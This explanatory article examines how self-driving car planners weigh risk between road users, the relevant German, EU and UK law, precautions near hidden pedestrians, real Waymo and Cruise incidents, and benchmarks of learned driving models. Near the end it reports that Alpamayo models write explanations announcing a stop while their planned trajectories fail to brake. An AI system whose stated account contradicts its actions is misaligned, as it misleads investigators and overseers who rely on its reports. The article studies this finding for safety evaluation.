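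Some weights are plainly bad, though. Suppose that only a cyclist and the car's passenger are at risk. On one trajectory, the cyclist's risk is 0.05 and the passenger's is zero. On another, both have a risk of 0.05. The second is worse for the passenger and no better for the cyclist, so nobody should want it. But with equal weights, the first gets a penalty of 0.025 for average risk plus 0.05 for inequality, or 0.075 in total, while the second gets 0.05 for average risk and nothing for inequality. If the worst possible harm is the same on both, the planner chooses the second.

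Philosophers call this the *levelling-down objection* to equality. Engineers can avoid it here by giving equality no more than half the weight of average risk, but Geisslinger and colleagues weighted the two equally in their tests.

### What the simulations found

The tests used 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenes, some recorded on real roads and others written by hand to be dangerous. Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They left responsibility out of the tests because the simulated traffic followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

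Most of the risks were close to zero, so the analysis focused on the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to considerably less risk than the selfish planner did, while the car's own risk was similar under both. This suggests that a car can protect others much better with little added risk to its passengers.

In the simulated crashes, however, total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable inaccuracy in the risk estimates and to the small number of crashes. Both explanations are plausible, but the clearest benefit is still a reduction in risk estimates that the planner itself calculates and is designed to minimise.

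A later variant shows how total harm can fall while the most vulnerable people do worse. In *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, Wei and Wang (2023) added a penalty for high total risk and a better network for predicting where other road users would go. They ran the original and modified versions on 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios.

| | Original planner | Variant |
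|---|---|---|
| Scenarios completed | 70.70% | 77.95% |
| Total harm | 22.35 | 18.16 |
| Harm to the car's own occupants | 11.50 | 9.86 |
| Harm to everyone else | 10.84 | 8.30 |
| Of which pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable users | 3.11 | 3.45 |

Total harm fell by 19 per cent. Harm to people in other vehicles (the difference between the last two rows) fell by 37 per cent, but harm to vulnerable road users rose by 11 per cent. Wei and Wang describe that rise as slight and suggest that the new penalty may carry too much weight. They changed the predictions and the cost function at the same time, so it is unclear which change was responsible. The original planner also failed to complete nearly 30 per cent of the scenarios, so this software is still far from a product.

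### Risk from the other driver's viewpoint

If a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, it may leave enough room but still surprise the driver, who didn't know the move was safe. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore estimate two risks for each pair of road users, one from the car's viewpoint and one from the other party's. The two can differ because a collision may injure one side more, and because one side may be less certain about what the other will do.

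Their criticism that the Munich planner ignores both kinds of difference is only half right. The planner ignores how well other people can predict the car, but its harm estimates depend on the masses of the two parties and on whether a person is inside a vehicle.

Tolksdorf and colleagues tested three planner settings. The *egoistic* setting minimised risk from the car's viewpoint, the *altruistic* one minimised it from everyone else's, and the *collective* one minimised the average of the two. All three were also designed to keep the car to its path and speed. The tests covered 683 CommonRoad scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions, 71 involved merging and 65 came from recordings of a US motorway.

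The collective setting increased the risk to the car by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent compared with the egoistic setting, and reduced the risk to every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic setting did worst overall. It put the car at much higher risk without consistently protecting others much better than the collective setting.

The car's behaviour also depended on how predictable it was to other drivers. In one merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when they were fairly certain what it would do, but slowed down and took a larger gap farther back when they were less certain.

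In the pedestrian example, the egoistic planner brakes because braking puts nobody in the car at risk. The altruistic planner swerves because that reduces the risk to others from 0.05 to 0.024. The collective planner also swerves if both drivers would put the chance of a crash at 8 per cent, since the total risk is then 0.048 for swerving and 0.05 for braking. But the oncoming driver has no reason to expect a swerve. If the planner estimates that this driver would put the chance of a crash at 9 per cent, the total risk of swerving rises to 0.051 and the collective planner brakes.

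Nobody has a good model of what other drivers expect. Tolksdorf and colleagues set this uncertainty by hand at a low, moderate or high level, the same for every other road user in a scenario. In real traffic, a surprised driver brakes late or swerves, which is the main reason to care about surprise. In these simulations, the other vehicles did not react, so a driver's uncertainty raised the calculated risk without changing what the driver did. The percentages therefore compare the planners by the study's own measure of risk, which includes the energy-based severity formula criticised earlier, and they don't predict how many injuries a collective planner would prevent.

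### What the law rules out

An ethics commission proposed rules for automated driving in 2017 at the German government's request. Koopman and Widen list the main ones: automated cars must cause less harm than human drivers, human life comes before animals and property, and the software may not contain logic that decides which specific people to harm in an unavoidable crash.

The commission's ninth rule bans any distinction by personal features such as age, sex or physical condition, and it bans offsetting one victim against another. It also accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. A planner that compares a risk of 0.05 for one person with 0.024 each for two others seems to fall under both the ban on offsetting and this exception, because it reduces the expected number of injuries by offsetting some people's risk against someone else's. The best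 way to reconcile the two parts is probably to read the rule as letting engineers set a general policy in advance, when nobody knows who the victims will be, but not letting them have the car choose between identified people.

Under the same rule, people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who are not involved. This clearly forbids driving onto a pavement to save the passengers. It is less clear whether the rule protects an oncoming driver, who has no part in the emergency but also creates traffic risk by driving.

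Germany turned some of this into law in 2021, when it amended its Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Section 1e requires such a vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable and the alternatives affect different legal interests, such as life and property, the system must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If every alternative endangers human life, the system may not give some people more weight than others based on personal characteristics.

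The Act settles the choice between hitting a person and hitting an empty parked car, but not the choice between A and B, because both endanger human life. It doesn't specify whether two people count for more than one person, or how to compare a slow impact that is certain with a fast one that is only possible. A planner could probably choose either option without breaking the rule on personal characteristics.

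That rule also limits how accurate a harm estimate can be. An 80-year-old is more likely than a 20-year-old to be seriously injured at 16 km/h, so a planner that used age would predict injuries better, but it would also steer towards younger people. Helmets raise a similar problem. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) cites the philosopher Patrick Lin's warning that a car that minimises harm might aim for a cyclist with a helmet, who is more likely to survive. A helmet is hardly a personal characteristic as age is, but few people would want to be put at greater risk for wearing one.

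Koopman and Widen report two recommendations about who bears risk, made by an expert group that advised the European Commission in 2020. No category of road user should face a higher risk because of automated cars, even if total harm falls, and the cars should adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk. If a regulator applied the first recommendation to software updates, Wei and Wang's variant would fail because it increased harm to vulnerable road users.

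The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, repeats the German ban on weighing people by personal characteristics. It also forbids prioritizing the protection of people inside the vehicle over that of people outside. The selfish planner in the Munich tests would break that rule because it gave other people's risk no weight.

British and UN texts focus on overall safety. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. According to Koopman and Widen, the Law Commission had also recommended two years earlier that any transfer of risk to vulnerable groups be avoided. Under a UN framework document quoted by Geisslinger and colleagues, an automated vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk". A manufacturer could meet standards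 like these with either A or B, provided its cars were safe enough overall.

### Duties to each road user

D'Amato and colleagues think that a car should meet its duty of care to every individual instead of trying to find the least harmful crash. They treat driving as a social contract, in which US traffic law and related court decisions define what road users owe each other. In their view, a car that meets these duties has done everything that law and ethics require. It may not breach its duty to one person to get a better result for another or for society as a whole.

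US courts accept *necessity* as a defence for breaking a rule, including a traffic rule, when somebody did so to prevent an imminent and greater harm and had no reasonable alternative. In a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a California judge wrote that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". The highest criminal court in Texas has held that a driver may leave the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed into it.

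D'Amato and colleagues turn these principles into a sequence for a planner that predicts a collision:

1. It looks for a trajectory that avoids the collision, keeps a proper distance from everyone and obeys the traffic code.
2. If there is none, it may come closer to the person it is about to hit, but not to anyone else.
3. If that is not enough, it may also break the traffic code, provided that it can return to lawful driving or reach a safe state afterwards.
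4. If no permitted trajectory avoids the collision, it uses all the braking and steering available to soften the impact, still without endangering anyone else.

Their worked example is almost the same as the case of the pedestrian at 15 m. If the opposite lane is empty, the car crosses the double yellow line and avoids the pedestrian. If another car is coming, it stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can. This is stricter than RSS, which would also accept gentler braking.

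The sequence also requires much less of the software than harm minimisation does. D'Amato and colleagues doubt that a car can predict the outcome of a collision several seconds ahead. They also distrust attempts to learn values from the public. In the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey in which people chose who should die in imaginary crashes, US respondents preferred to sacrifice people who were elderly or obese or who had criminal records.

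The drawback is that the duty-based car ignores severity and probability when it decides whether to involve somebody else. This adds almost no expected harm when the chance of a head-on crash is 8 per cent. At 1 per cent, braking leads to 0.044 more expected serious injuries than swerving, because the expected harm of swerving drops to 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006. If the brakes have failed and hitting the pedestrian at full speed carries a 50 per cent chance of serious injury, the car accepts about ten times as much expected harm as it has to, even when the chance of a head-on crash is 8 per cent.

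The principles that D'Amato and colleagues say cleanly resolve dilemmas do so only when one of the options would endanger someone not already involved. If two pedestrians step out together and the car can miss either of them but not both, it already owes a duty to each and can't meet both duties. The sequence does not determine which pedestrian it should hit. Choosing between them seems to require some comparison of harm, even if only of impact speeds.

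### Is swerving worse than staying in lane?

The duty-based view depends on a moral difference between hitting the person already in front of the car and steering towards somebody else. The philosopher Philippa Foot held that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. On her account, the driver of a runaway tram may turn it towards one person to spare five, because the driver would harm somebody either way, but a bystander at a switch may not, because the bystander could avoid harming anyone by doing nothing.

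A self-driving car is more like the driver of the trolley. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, note that a trolley has an initial setting, while a planner has none and computes every trajectory it considers. Staying in the lane is therefore as much a choice as leaving it. This weakens the case for treating a swerve as uniquely wrong, although oncoming drivers may still reasonably expect other cars to keep to their side of the road.

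In a 2025 book, Paulo and Kirchmair accept that a car may swerve to avoid a greater harm, but not that it may use a person as a tool. *Enter Technico*, Hölzer's 2025 review of the book, describes their example of using a person this way. The brakes of an empty car fail as it approaches five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to send a small car with one passenger into its path. Paulo and Kirchmair consider that impermissible. Option B doesn't use the oncoming driver as a tool, because the swerve works best if that driver isn't there.

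Hölzer doubts that swerving is acceptable. He points out that philosophers have never agreed on why people may redirect harm in some cases but not others, and that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who devised the bystander case, later gave up the view that the bystander may turn the trolley. He also thinks idealised examples are a poor guide to what a real car can do, and argues that braking should be the default in a crash.

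Braking in a straight line is a good default when another car is coming, since a mistaken swerve can do far more harm than a mistaken decision to brake. But when the opposite lane is clearly empty, a car that brakes in a straight line would hit a pedestrian just to stay out of that lane.

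## Slowing down before the danger is visible

The car has to choose between options A and B only because it reaches the parked cars at 50 km/h. At 40 km/h, it would stop in about 11 m, with 4 m to spare, and nobody would have to weigh the pedestrian's injuries against the oncoming driver's. The spare distance also leaves room for errors in the assumptions, since the car would still stop in time if the delay were 0.5 s or if the grip were only 6 m/s².

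Once the pedestrian is visible, braking can't prevent the collision, though it easily could have a second or two earlier. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 1.4 s and about 17 m of road. Driving at the lower speed adds 1.8 s for every 100 m of parked cars.

To produce this behaviour, a planner has to allow for people it can't see as well as look further ahead. A planner that looks ten seconds ahead but considers only visible road users would still pass the parked cars at 50 km/h, because it has detected nobody to slow down for.

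*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three collisions between driverless Waymo cars and road users that other vehicles had hidden from view. In San Francisco, one Waymo hit a passenger car that had been behind a city bus, and another hit a cyclist who had been behind a delivery truck. In Phoenix, a Waymo collided with a vehicle that was turning left across its path, hidden by an SUV in the next lane. Only minor injuries resulted.

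### A speed limit for passing parked cars

The simplest method is to assume that every hidden space big enough to hold a person contains someone about to cross. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) turns this assumption into a speed limit that changes as the car drives.

A simplified version of the calculation starts with the time T that a pedestrian needs, after coming into view, to reach the car's path. If the car is less than vT away at that moment, it passes before the pedestrian gets there. If it is farther away than its stopping distance, it can stop. The dangerous distances are those in between, and there are none if

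vt + v²/(2a) ≤ vT, which means v ≤ 2a(T − t)

where v is the car's speed, t its delay and a its braking. With a delay of 0.3 s and braking of 8 m/s², the limits are:

| Distance from hiding place to car's path | Pedestrian walks at 5 km/h | Child runs at 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 24 km/h | 3.5 km/h |
| 1.5 m | 45 km/h | 14 km/h |
| 2 m | 66 km/h | 24 km/h |

The pedestrian's speed makes a large difference. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, has a test in which a child-sized dummy comes out from behind a large parked vehicle at 5 km/h, but Graubohm and colleagues point out that even young children can run twice as fast. Distance matters just as much, so moving over is often a less disruptive precaution than slowing down. If a car in the middle of a 3 m lane moves 0.6 m to the left, it stays in its lane, and the limit on its speed, allowing for a running child who starts 1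 m from its original path, rises from 3.5 to 16 km/h.

A car that keeps to such a limit won't hit a pedestrian with its front if it reacts and brakes as assumed, detects every place where a pedestrian could be hidden from view, and meets nobody faster or closer than the calculation allows for. Graubohm and colleagues leave out cases where a child runs into the side of the car.

Graubohm and colleagues found that self-driving cars would have to drive at "dramatically reduced speeds" even without worst-case assumptions. Even prudent human drivers usually pass parked cars at close to normal speed. German law partly supports them with a *principle of trust*, which lets drivers assume that adults, but not children, will follow the traffic rules. After an accident, a human driver has to defend one choice of speed, but a developer chooses for a whole fleet. They therefore want a public debate about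 which assumptions are acceptable.

### What RSS and EU law require near hidden pedestrians

The fourth RSS rule, to be careful where you cannot see far, has its own test for pedestrians. According to Graubohm and colleagues, a car is not responsible for hitting someone who comes out of a hidden space if the car stops accelerating as soon as the pedestrian can be seen and its average speed from then until the collision is lower than the pedestrian's.

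The second condition is very strict. In option A, the car averages 36 km/h between the moment the pedestrian appears and the impact, so it would be responsible for hitting anyone moving slower than that, which is about the speed of an Olympic sprinter. Graubohm and colleagues calculate that RSS may require cars to drive below 10 km/h near hidden spaces. They find this hard to reconcile with other passages in the RSS papers, which describe slowing down for every possible hidden pedestrian as too defensive.

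The condition also allows a higher speed when the pedestrian is moving faster. A car may drive faster past a running child than past a walking adult and still not be held responsible for a collision, even though it needs to drive more slowly to avoid hitting the child. This makes the condition a poor way to set a speed, though it makes some sense as a rule about blame, since a person who dashes out is harder to anticipate.

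The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles instead requires the vehicle to slow by at least 20 km/h before any collision with a pedestrian who crosses from a hidden space. Graubohm and colleagues consider this physically impossible in some cases. With the usual braking delay and tyre grip, a car at 50 km/h needs about 12 m to slow to 30 km/h, so it can't comply if someone steps out 8 m ahead.

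Requiring a fixed reduction in speed also doesn't account for how slowly a car was already moving. By Waymo's figures, the taxi in Santa Monica slowed by about 18 km/h or slightly more, so it might have failed this test. A car that slowed from 50 to 30 km/h would pass, although it would hit the child about three times as fast as the taxi did.

### Plans that include a way to stop

Treating every hidden space as occupied makes the car slower than it needs to be. Suppose the car's sensors had a clear view of the whole pavement behind a van two seconds ago and detected no one. Someone walking at 5 km/h covers less than 3 m in that time, so part of the hidden space must still be empty.

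Nyberg and colleagues build on this idea. Their software keeps a set of all the positions and speeds that a hidden road user could have. At each step it extends the set to cover everywhere those road users could have gone, and removes any areas that the car can now see are empty. The planner then plans for a hoped-for future, in which visible road users move as predicted and nobody emerges, and for others in which somebody does. It can aim for a quick, comfortable drive in the first future as long as the car can still avoid a collision in the rest. For example, it can approach a blind junction slowly but plan to speed up once the view opens and the road is clear.

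Many such systems rely on a *fail-safe trajectory*, an emergency plan that brings the car to a safe stop. The software works in a cycle:

1. The planner proposes the next short stretch of driving.
2. The software looks for a fail-safe trajectory that starts where that stretch ends.
3. It checks both against everything that other road users could do under the assumptions.
4. If both pass, the car drives the stretch, and the new fail-safe trajectory replaces the old one.
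5. If either fails, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory that it verified in the previous cycle.

The proof uses induction, like the one for RSS, to show that if the car starts with a verified way to stop, it always has one. Ordinary model predictive control does not guarantee this.

The guarantee depends on what the engineers assume about hidden spaces. Nyberg and colleagues assume that the car correctly detects everything in its line of sight and that hidden road users obey the traffic rules. A child who runs into the road without looking may violate the second assumption. If the software includes such a child among the possible road users, it can't verify a plan to pass the parked cars at 50 km/h, so the car has to slow down beforehand. Otherwise, the plan passes every check, but the proof doesn't cover a collision with the child.

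When an assumption fails and the guarantee no longer applies, the software needs another method, such as minimising expected harm, instead of simply following the fail-safe trajectory. If that trajectory specifies comfortable braking at 4 m/s², the car would hit the pedestrian at about 37 km/h, although full braking would reduce the impact speed to 16 km/h.

Nyberg and colleagues also warn against adding a safety layer to a planner that doesn't account for it. The planner keeps choosing speeds that fail the layer's checks, so the layer keeps braking. Their own planner accounts for the checks in advance, which avoids this braking. They demonstrated it in simulation. It controls only speed, so it can't move the car sideways to get a better view.

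### Setting speed from a tolerated injury rate

All of these methods treat a hidden pedestrian as either possible or impossible. *Precautionary safety*, described in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022), also takes into account how often somebody steps out. Engineers first set a minimum average time between accidents of a given severity, then estimate the average time between events that could lead to one. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the largest share of those events that may end in a collision of that severity.

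Suppose somebody unexpectedly steps out within 50 m of the car once every 1,000 hours, and the norm allows one impact above 20 km/h every 10,000 hours. At most 10 per cent of these events may lead to such an impact. If pedestrians are equally likely to appear at any distance up to 50 m, a car that brakes fully from 50 km/h still hits them at more than 20 km/h in 29 per cent of events. This falls to 18 per cent from 40 km/h and just under 10 per cent from 30 km/h, so the car can drive no faster than about 30 km/h. If children stepped out ten times as often outside a school, at most 1 per cent of events could lead to such an impact, and the limit would drop to 20 km/h.

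These numbers are invented and the norm is far too lax for a real car, but they show why the method suits places where the danger varies with the time of day. The proof is statistical, so it supports a claim about millions of hours of driving but doesn't guarantee any one pedestrian's safety. It also depends on the frequency of rare events, which is hard to estimate.

Precaution can also create danger for someone else. In *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, published by the engineering society SAE, Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues (2026) simulated a car at risk of both hitting a jaywalking pedestrian and being hit from behind by a following vehicle. Their framework turns acceptable rates of accidents, injuries and deaths into limits on the planned trajectory, and adjusts those limits to the conditions and the car's capabilities. They report that setting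 limits for several levels of injury made the car safer. This is plausible because a single limit on accidents would count a light bump from behind as much as a pedestrian's death.

The pedestrian's safety conflicts most with the following driver's when our car has to brake hard. Suppose a driver is following 15 m behind our car at 50 km/h, takes a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s². If our car brakes fully, this driver hits it at about 21 km/h. If both cars are instead travelling at 40 km/h, with the gap proportionately reduced to 12 m, our car can stop for the pedestrian by braking at only 5.3 m/s², and the following driver stops about 2 m short of it. In this example, slowing down early protects the pedestrian without causing a rear-end collision.

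US courts often judge precautions by a similar comparison, the Hand formula. A person may be liable for failing to take a precaution if its burden is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. *Towards Computational Foreseeability* (Kraus, Boggess and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to a self-driving car and a child who chases a ball into the road. In a quiet neighbourhood, it estimates the burden of stopping at 28,000 and the expected loss at about 1.16 million, so the car should have stopped. On a busy highway, a sudden stop would cause a rear-end crash, and the estimated burden of about 1.88 million exceeds the expected loss of 0.87 million.

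The highway result is less secure than it looks because it seems to depend on treating a fatal rear-end crash as certain. The burden is only 9,000 more than the 1,869,000 that Kraus and colleagues assign to a death. If the chance of a death were below about 46 per cent, the formula would favour stopping on the highway too. They offer the numbers as an illustration, and the parties in a real case would have to argue over each one.

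### Santa Monica, 23 January 2026

The crash described in the first section happened at about 8:30 on a Friday morning. According to the NTSB, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign beside an elementary school. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The taxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned the corner, and was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h). The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) before the point of impact.

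Waymo says in its defence that its taxi hit the child at under 6 mph and that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. The Robot Report, a trade publication, notes that the 14 mph figure is difficult to verify because the company has not released a video. The NTSB has video from the school and from the taxi, but its preliminary account gives no impact speed.

Even if both figures are right, they describe only what happened after the child became visible. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that the taxi should instead be compared with a careful human driver who adjusts to the risks of the place. He considers a child appearing from between cars outside a school an ordinary event: "it's called a Friday at school dropoff." Waymo's model of a human driver covers only the response to a visible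 conflict, not any caution before it.

Waymo's figures suggest that the taxi would have stopped before it reached the child if it had been driving 2 mph slower, at the 15 mph limit of the zone it had just left, and had braked from the same point just as hard. At a constant braking rate, the distance a car needs is proportional to the difference between the squares of its starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 mph takes 15² = 225.

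A slower approach could also have made up for a human's slower reactions. Assuming the taxi took 0.3 s to react and both vehicles braked at 8 m/s², the human driver in Waymo's comparison would have stopped in time if approaching at 12 mph.

The taxi was driving 8 mph below the limit, perhaps out of caution or perhaps because it had just turned a corner and was still speeding up. Koopman acknowledges that nobody outside the company knows whether the software had adapted to the school run. He relied on an earlier official description of the SUV as double-parked, which would have been a clearer sign that children were getting out. If the NTSB is right that the SUV was waiting in a queue, his case is a little weaker. But the taxi had just been outside the school at drop-off time, and slowing from 17 to 15 mph adds less than two seconds per 100 m. The taxi could probably still have avoided the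 collision when it turned the corner, even if it no longer could once the child appeared.

That earlier description comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA opened its investigation with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), dated 28 January. Like Koopman, the agency asks whether the taxi "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA also plans to examine how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, and what the taxi did after the impact.

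The regulator later asked Waymo how its cars identify school zones and groups of children, whether their behaviour in school zones varies by location, and what relevant changes it had made to the software. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. A later Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, mentions the Santa Monica investigation but gives no outcome. The NTSB has not yet published a probable cause.

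### The cost of caution

A car that slows or stops when other drivers don't expect it may get hit from behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind:

| What the Waymo was doing | Rear-end crashes |
|---|---|
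| Standing at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
| Giving way to a pedestrian or vehicle | 6 |
| Stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of stopped cars | 1 |

These figures are weak evidence that caution causes crashes. Half of the rear-end crashes happened at stop signs and traffic lights, where any driver would have stopped. Caution could have contributed to the six in which the Waymo was giving way and to some of the 13 in which it was moving, but the counts don't show whether a human driver would have braked less. In another case, a Waymo in Phoenix braked and changed lanes for a dog, and the vehicle behind hit the Waymo.

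The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) gives similar figures for Los Angeles County. The Waymo was stopped in 82 of the 186 crashes reported there so far this year, and more than 80 per cent of the 186 caused no apparent injury. We can't tell whether 82 is a high number without knowing how much time the cars spend stopped.

Any harm from excess caution also has to be weighed against the crashes that caution prevents. Waymo estimates that its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. Understanding AI reviewed the crash reports and found them consistent with Waymo's safety claims.

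Stopping in a bad place is a clearer problem. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not approved to use, near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 m past the entrance ramp, where there was no hard shoulder. Just over two minutes later, an SUV tried to get round it and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 m) onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. A passenger in Miami said another Waymo reached the edge of its service area, braked sharply and blocked a highway ramp for 45 minutes.

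These cases show a weakness in fail-safe trajectories. A proof that the car can always stop is much less useful if the stopping place is dangerous, so the software has to check that place as well as the path to it.

Standing still can also be wrong after an impact. In Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over his foot at 4 mph and then stayed on it for more than eight minutes. Moving off can be much worse. In San Francisco in 2023, another driver's car threw a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped with her underneath, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). A simple rule to stop and stay put would have prevented the dragging, but to get off the teenager's foot, the car would have had to detect that he was trapped.

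Hard braking can also hurt the people inside. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* summarises a review of US workplace-safety records by the news site TechCrunch. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in three cities in 2025, largely from hard braking. One driver in Phoenix was unable to work for more than 150 days. In at least two incidents the car braked hard for no clear reason. Test drivers for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also described sudden braking for debris that wasn't there.

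Zoox responded that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles its fleet had driven in tests. BGR gives no injury rate per mile, so we can't compare these drivers' rate with that of people who drive ordinary cars for a living. Braking for debris that doesn't exist is a perception error that a car could make at any speed. Slowing at 2 m/s² before a row of parked cars is a quarter as hard as an emergency stop at 8 m/s², and it makes an emergency stop less likely to be needed.

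## Learned driving and safety models in emergencies

RSS, rulebooks and harm-minimising planners follow instructions written by engineers, whereas learned models get their behaviour from data. Engineers use learned models for three jobs. An end-to-end driving model turns camera images into a trajectory. A learned safety estimate scores a situation or proposed action, for example by its likelihood of ending in a collision, while other software drives the vehicle. A learned emergency policy decides how to brake or steer once a crash is close.

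End-to-end models learn mostly by *imitation*, copying recorded human driving, and human drivers usually avoid emergencies. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, searched nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and found only a handful of frames in which a car was still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed. Developers of safety estimates and emergency policies therefore rely on simulations and staged tests, which can contain any number of emergencies but are only as realistic as the developers make them.

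### Hazards added to real scenes

*ReactBench-AD* creates the missing emergencies by editing real camera images. It uses 4,273 scenes from two collections of recorded driving, NAVSIM and one published by the chipmaker Nvidia. To each scene it adds a standing pedestrian, a pedestrian crossing at 1.4 m/s or a stationary car. It places the object where the recorded car's front bumper was 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 s later, so a car that drove as recorded would hit it. Only the pixels of the object and its shadow differ from the original, so any systematic change in a model's plan must come from the object.

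The researchers scored both plans against the inserted object. The plan for the unedited scene shows what would happen if the model ignored the hazard. A plan counted as safe if, for four seconds, it avoided every collision that would be the car's fault and, where map data existed, stayed on the road. When both plans led to a collision, they compared the car's speed at first contact, so a model got credit for a slower impact.

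They tested six models. Four are *vision-language-action models*, which build on software trained to handle images and text. DriveWAM and SimWAM are *world-action models*, which build on video generators. These are the results for a standing pedestrian:

| Model | Safe plans, pedestrian 1 s ahead | Safe plans, 2 s ahead | Contact speed at 2 s, ignoring and then reacting to the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
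| Alpamayo 1.5 | 5.1% | 38.0% | 21.3 → 12.5 km/h |
| Alpamayo 2 | 0.7% | 18.1% | 21.0 → 15.1 km/h |
| DriveWAM | 0.1% | 2.2% | 18.6 → 17.7 km/h |
| AutoVLA | 0.2% | 1.3% | 18.2 → 18.1 km/h |
| SimWAM | 0 | 1.1% | 18.8 → 17.6 km/h |
| ReCogDrive | 0 | 0.7% | 19.8 → 18.6 km/h |

The figures for Nvidia's two Alpamayo models are for Nvidia's own scenes, which resemble the models' training data. The other four models drove in NAVSIM scenes, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The best result for any combination of model, object and distance was Alpamayo 1.5's 38 per cent, which still left 62 per cent of the plans unsafe.

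Those pedestrians were not hard to avoid. No car in the test was going faster than 40 km/h. At that speed, a car 2 s from impact could have stopped in time by braking immediately at 2.8 m/s², about a third of what good tyres allow.

Some collisions were unavoidable, meaning that no constant braking of up to 8 m/s² along the recorded path would have prevented them. This happened only at 0.5 s, in 22 per cent of the NAVSIM scenes and 28 per cent of Nvidia's. Excluding these scenes changed the models' safety gains by at most 0.2 percentage points. The definition assumes no delay before braking, so at 0.5 s a collision counts as unavoidable only above about 29 km/h. With the 0.3 s delay from the pedestrian example, the limit would be about 12 km/h, and most of the scenes at 0.5 s would probably count as unavoidable.

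An ordinary object detector found 99.3 per cent of the objects, which suggests that the models did not ignore them simply for looking fake. The researchers also took 308 real scenes with a stationary vehicle ahead and changed only the car's own speed data. The three models they could test this way produced no safe plans at 0.5 or 1 s, and at most 1 per cent of their plans were safe at 1.5 s.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), by Yang, Huang and colleagues, tested six driving models by erasing real pedestrians from recorded scenes. It found 787 cases in which a model needed to avoid a pedestrian, most of them with the car's speed altered. The models genuinely did so in only 15 (1.9 per cent). One model, SimLingo, moved its plan towards the pedestrian more often than away.

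### Recognising a hazard without braking for it

The Alpamayo models write a short explanation before each trajectory. *ReactBench-AD* found that in the vast majority of scenes with an inserted pedestrian, the explanation changed to mention the pedestrian and include an instruction to slow down or stop, but the trajectory usually did not slow enough. After a crash, an investigator who had only the text might conclude that the car had tried to stop.

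The text itself was often wrong about stationary cars. Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary in only a third of the scenes, and more often advised keeping a distance from it, as if it were moving.

Changing the models' explanations did little to prevent collisions. With an object 2 s ahead, the researchers replaced Alpamayo 1.5's explanation with an order to come to a full stop immediately. This raised the share of collision-free plans by 7 to 15 percentage points, but more than half of the plans still led to a collision. In the newer Alpamayo 2, no replacement text changed the share by more than 2.6 points. Alpamayo 2 recognised standing pedestrians about as often as its predecessor but braked less for them.

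Cercola and colleagues looked for the cause by removing one of Alpamayo 1.5's inputs at a time. Removing the record of the car's own recent movement changed the planned distance along the road about ten times as much as blanking out the cameras. A model that copies human drivers could easily learn to rely on the car's recent movement, because in normal traffic a car's speed over the next few seconds is usually close to its speed over the last few.

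The model's internal representation of the images contained enough information for a simple classifier to distinguish almost perfectly between scenes with an obstacle and otherwise identical scenes without one. Yet in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 m ahead, the model's planned path ran into it.

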